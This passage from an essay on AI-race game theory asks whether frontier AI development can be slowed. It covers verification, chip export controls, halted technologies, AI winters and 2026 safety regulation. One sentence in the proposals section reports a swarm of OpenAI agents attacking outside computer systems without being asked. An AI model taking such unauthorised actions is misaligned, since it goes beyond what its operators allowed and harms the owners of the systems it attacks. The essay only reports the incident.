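A does best by doing what it expects B to do. If B slows down, A gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing; if B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 2 by racing. Suppose A thinks that B will slow down with probability p. Slowing down is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is better only if p is above two thirds. Two laboratories that each think the other is 60 per cent likely to slow down will therefore both race, and each will get 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had slowed down.

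Verification can help by reducing A's loss if it slows down while B races. If inspectors at B warned A early enough for A to catch up, that outcome might be worth 1.5 to A instead of 0. A would then need to be only one-third sure that B would slow down too. A penalty makes racing less attractive. If the expected penalty is more than 2, slowing down is better for A whatever it believes about B. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, the penalty imposed on those caught has to be more than 4.

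The problem is harder if winning alone is worth 5, for example because the winner could dominate the market. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other laboratory does, so trust doesn't help. Verification can still work if the game continues. If the numbers are monthly gains over a year, each laboratory gets 48 when both slow down throughout. A laboratory that races secretly for k months, until its rival finds out and joins in, gets 5k + 2(12 − k), or 24 + 3k. That is more than 48 only if the secret lasts longer than eight months.

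More competitors make agreement harder. If a laboratory has five rivals and thinks each is 90 per cent likely to slow down, the chance that all five will is 59 per cent, assuming they decide independently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for situations like this, in which the least cautious participant determines the outcome.

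In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes verification by outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some bank regulators work inside banks. They would check training methods as well as finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Verification between countries would be much harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

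It is unclear which version of the game the companies are playing. Chief scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which suggests that many influential people at rival companies would prefer a joint slowdown. But signing a statement is easy, and a slowdown could benefit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Amodei says that Anthropic's example encourages a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that staying ahead to set this example also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

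### A letter and a shortage of chips

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and one signatory, Elon Musk, unveiled his own AI company less than four months later. The letter took away no money, chips or staff, so it shows only that developers ignored a request. That is much weaker evidence that nobody can stop AI than recovery from an obstacle would be, although people often cite the letter for that claim. Amodei also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

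American controls on chip exports are a better test, because they made an important input scarce. In October 2022 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, and a year later the government banned that too. By then Chinese companies had bought many H800s. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, and rewrote low-level software to make up for the slow connections. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. American prosecutors have brought cases against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips, and China's government has urged companies to buy domestic ones.

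On 3 December 2026, Raschka estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Moonshot is Chinese and the leading closed models are American, so four years of controls have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier.

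These figures don't show that the controls had no effect, because without them the Chinese models might have been level or ahead. The difference in capability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month gap represents as much progress as a six-month gap did before. At METR's latest rate of improvement, a model three months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long.

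Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip, under certain conditions. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the government arranged to take a share of the revenue. This is some evidence that the process continues when people try to stop it, since commercial interests helped loosen the controls through politics. But it also suggests that the American government did not always put the technological race first when it conflicted with commerce.

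### Technologies that people did stop

Nuclear power once had strong commercial and government support. American utilities ordered well over two hundred reactors, then cancelled more than a hundred and ordered no more for about thirty years. Many of the cancellations came before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors had become slower and more expensive to build, demand for electricity grew less than expected, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. The most recent American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate. France and China kept building reactors, but nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent.

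AI shares some of these weaknesses. Data centres are large and visible, they need a lot of electricity, and people nearby can object. A serious accident could also turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power. But a developer can release several models in the time it takes to build a reactor, and the cost of a given level of AI capability falls quickly. AI has even helped nuclear power recover. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, so that its owner could reopen it.

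Dozens of countries prohibit human germline editing, which changes genes that a person's descendants will inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Prohibition is relatively easy because doctors risk their licences and few parents need the technique. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without it. Anyone hoping to improve a child's abilities would also have to wait years to see whether the editing had worked.

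AI developers have much stronger incentives, since customers pay for improvements within weeks and competitors can gain an advantage almost as fast. The leading companies do need rare skills and equipment, which gives governments some of the control they have over doctors. But the restraint on germline editing may not last either. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be safe.

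Supersonic passenger flight failed mostly because too few passengers would pay for it. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from 1976 to 2003, but it used far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Airlines instead competed on price, at a speed that satisfied most passengers. Something similar could happen to AI if most buyers settled for cheap models such as Amazon's Ergo. But Concorde's only advantage was speed, whereas a more capable model may be able to do new kinds of work.

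In all three cases, most customers had an acceptable substitute: coal and gas, embryo testing, or a slower aircraft. Countries that gave up the technology also did not fear that a rival would use it to gain military dominance. Governments do have that fear about AI, so nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison than nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty but kept thousands of them. A slowdown like those of the other technologies is most likely if customers have a good substitute for greater capability, such as last year's model at a tenth of the price.

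### When the money ran out

AI research has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had failed to deliver on its promises, and support soon ended at all but a few British universities. American military funders also gave less. Funding returned around 1980 for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In 1987 the market for the special computers that ran many of these programs collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. The programs were also expensive to update, and funders withdrew again.

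Both times, sponsors stopped paying because the results fell short of what researchers had promised. Today's industry also depends on expectations, and investors or lenders who lost confidence could force a company such as OpenAI to shrink. But AI now has more than a billion users and tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and it has already produced results in mathematics. Models that anyone can download would remain in use even if their developers went bankrupt. Another collapse in funding would probably slow the growth of AI rather than return it to a few university departments.

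Much of AI's recovery from both winters depended on people who were not trying to build intelligent machines, so the recovery is weaker evidence of an optimising system than it might seem. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition program called AlexNet on two Nvidia graphics cards, and its success brought money back to neural networks, the method behind today's models. Video game players had paid for the development of those cards because they wanted better pictures. If they had been content with simple graphics, the recovery might have taken much longer.

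A defender of the strong claim can answer that this is how development continues by another route in a large system, through whichever industry happens to need the same machinery. That may be true, but the argument could make almost any late recovery count as persistence. A fairer test would set a time limit for recovery in advance. AI failed that test in both winters if the limit is a few years, but passed if it is forty.

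### Rules on use and rules on capability

Most of the new rules for AI control how people build and use it, not how capable it may become. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, outside auditors and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page pact that makes self-regulation the official American response to a series of safety failures.

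According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that minimum standards are due a month later for internal controls meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could meet every deadline while making its models more capable as fast as it liked. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also supported building data centres rapidly despite local concerns, so the government was encouraging growth in capability too.

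The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it too deals mainly with how people use AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that affect people's jobs or education, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, starting in December 2026. As adopted in 2024, the Act also made developers of the largest general models test for serious risks. It did not limit those models' abilities, though the cost of compliance could slow a developer slightly.

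China's proposed export controls would limit the transfer of AI technology abroad but do little to slow Chinese developers at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the October draft covers 23 AI technologies and the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The rules might slow the industry as a whole by reducing the transfers between laboratories that the shared acceleration in Burtsev's model depends on.

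Rules on how AI is used can indirectly slow or speed up gains in capability. A ban on a profitable product leaves a developer with less money for chips. But safeguards can make a powerful model acceptable to sell, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the sales help pay for the next model.

Only a few proposals would slow capability directly. Amodei's plan in September had three steps: evaluators inside each company, limits agreed between democratic countries and their companies, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*,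 reports support from other major developers and mixed reactions from policymakers. The headline of ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) indicates that the industry was also divided.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

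A speed limit on AI progress needs a measure of progress, and developers could look for gains that the measure misses. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring prediction error, but a limit on that alone would have allowed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o3, because the two models had about the same prediction error.

Limits on chips would weaken over time too. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, the law allows nobody more than 1,000, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The limit would stop working after a little over four years. It would last longer if it also slowed research on better algorithms, which needs chips for experiments. Such a limit could still be worthwhile, because four years is more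 than twice as long as the delay Amodei hopes for. None of these proposals has become a binding limit on the leading developers, so there is no evidence yet of how far the process would continue under one.

### Does saying that it has begun make it unstoppable?

Some people object to the claim that a singularity is in progress because belief in it could make it true. If officials think superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they have little reason to slow it and strong reason to try to get it first. In its AI plan of July 2025, the American government declared that the country was in a race for "global dominance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and cite research which found that people connected with the United States had constructed and promoted almost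 all of the story that it is. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

China called the proposal to slow AI development a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A country that is behind might well see such a proposal as an attempt to keep it there, especially since Amodei also wants the United States to maintain its chip controls.

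Karpf argues that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He thinks that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, but that regulation changes what makes money. Talk of inevitability can hide this by making the decisions of executives and politicians look like forces of nature. It also suits companies that want investment and light regulation.

A process that is under way may still be stoppable, and people who say it has begun can also want to restrain it. Jack Clark, for example, both announced the singularity and called for stricter regulation. Denying that anything unusual is happening has its own dangers, because people may then wait until they have less time to act. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, but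 the people deciding how to respond would have thought no faster. If AI speeds up technology in this way, people will find it harder to obstruct the process later, even if the incentives behind it become no stronger.

Even the strong claim doesn't imply inevitability, because a large enough push can send an optimising system so far off course that it doesn't return. Someone could consistently believe both that the economy is directed towards intelligence and that a treaty on chips would stop the process.

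In the game between the two laboratories, the effect of such a claim seems to depend on what people conclude from it. Suppose each laboratory starts out 75 per cent sure that the other will slow down, which is enough for both to do so. If talk of an unstoppable race reduces that to 60 per cent, both will race, and the talk will seem to have been right. If they hear instead that the race has become dangerous, and this lowers the value of racing together from 2 to 1, each needs to be only half sure that the other will slow down, so at 60 per cent both do.
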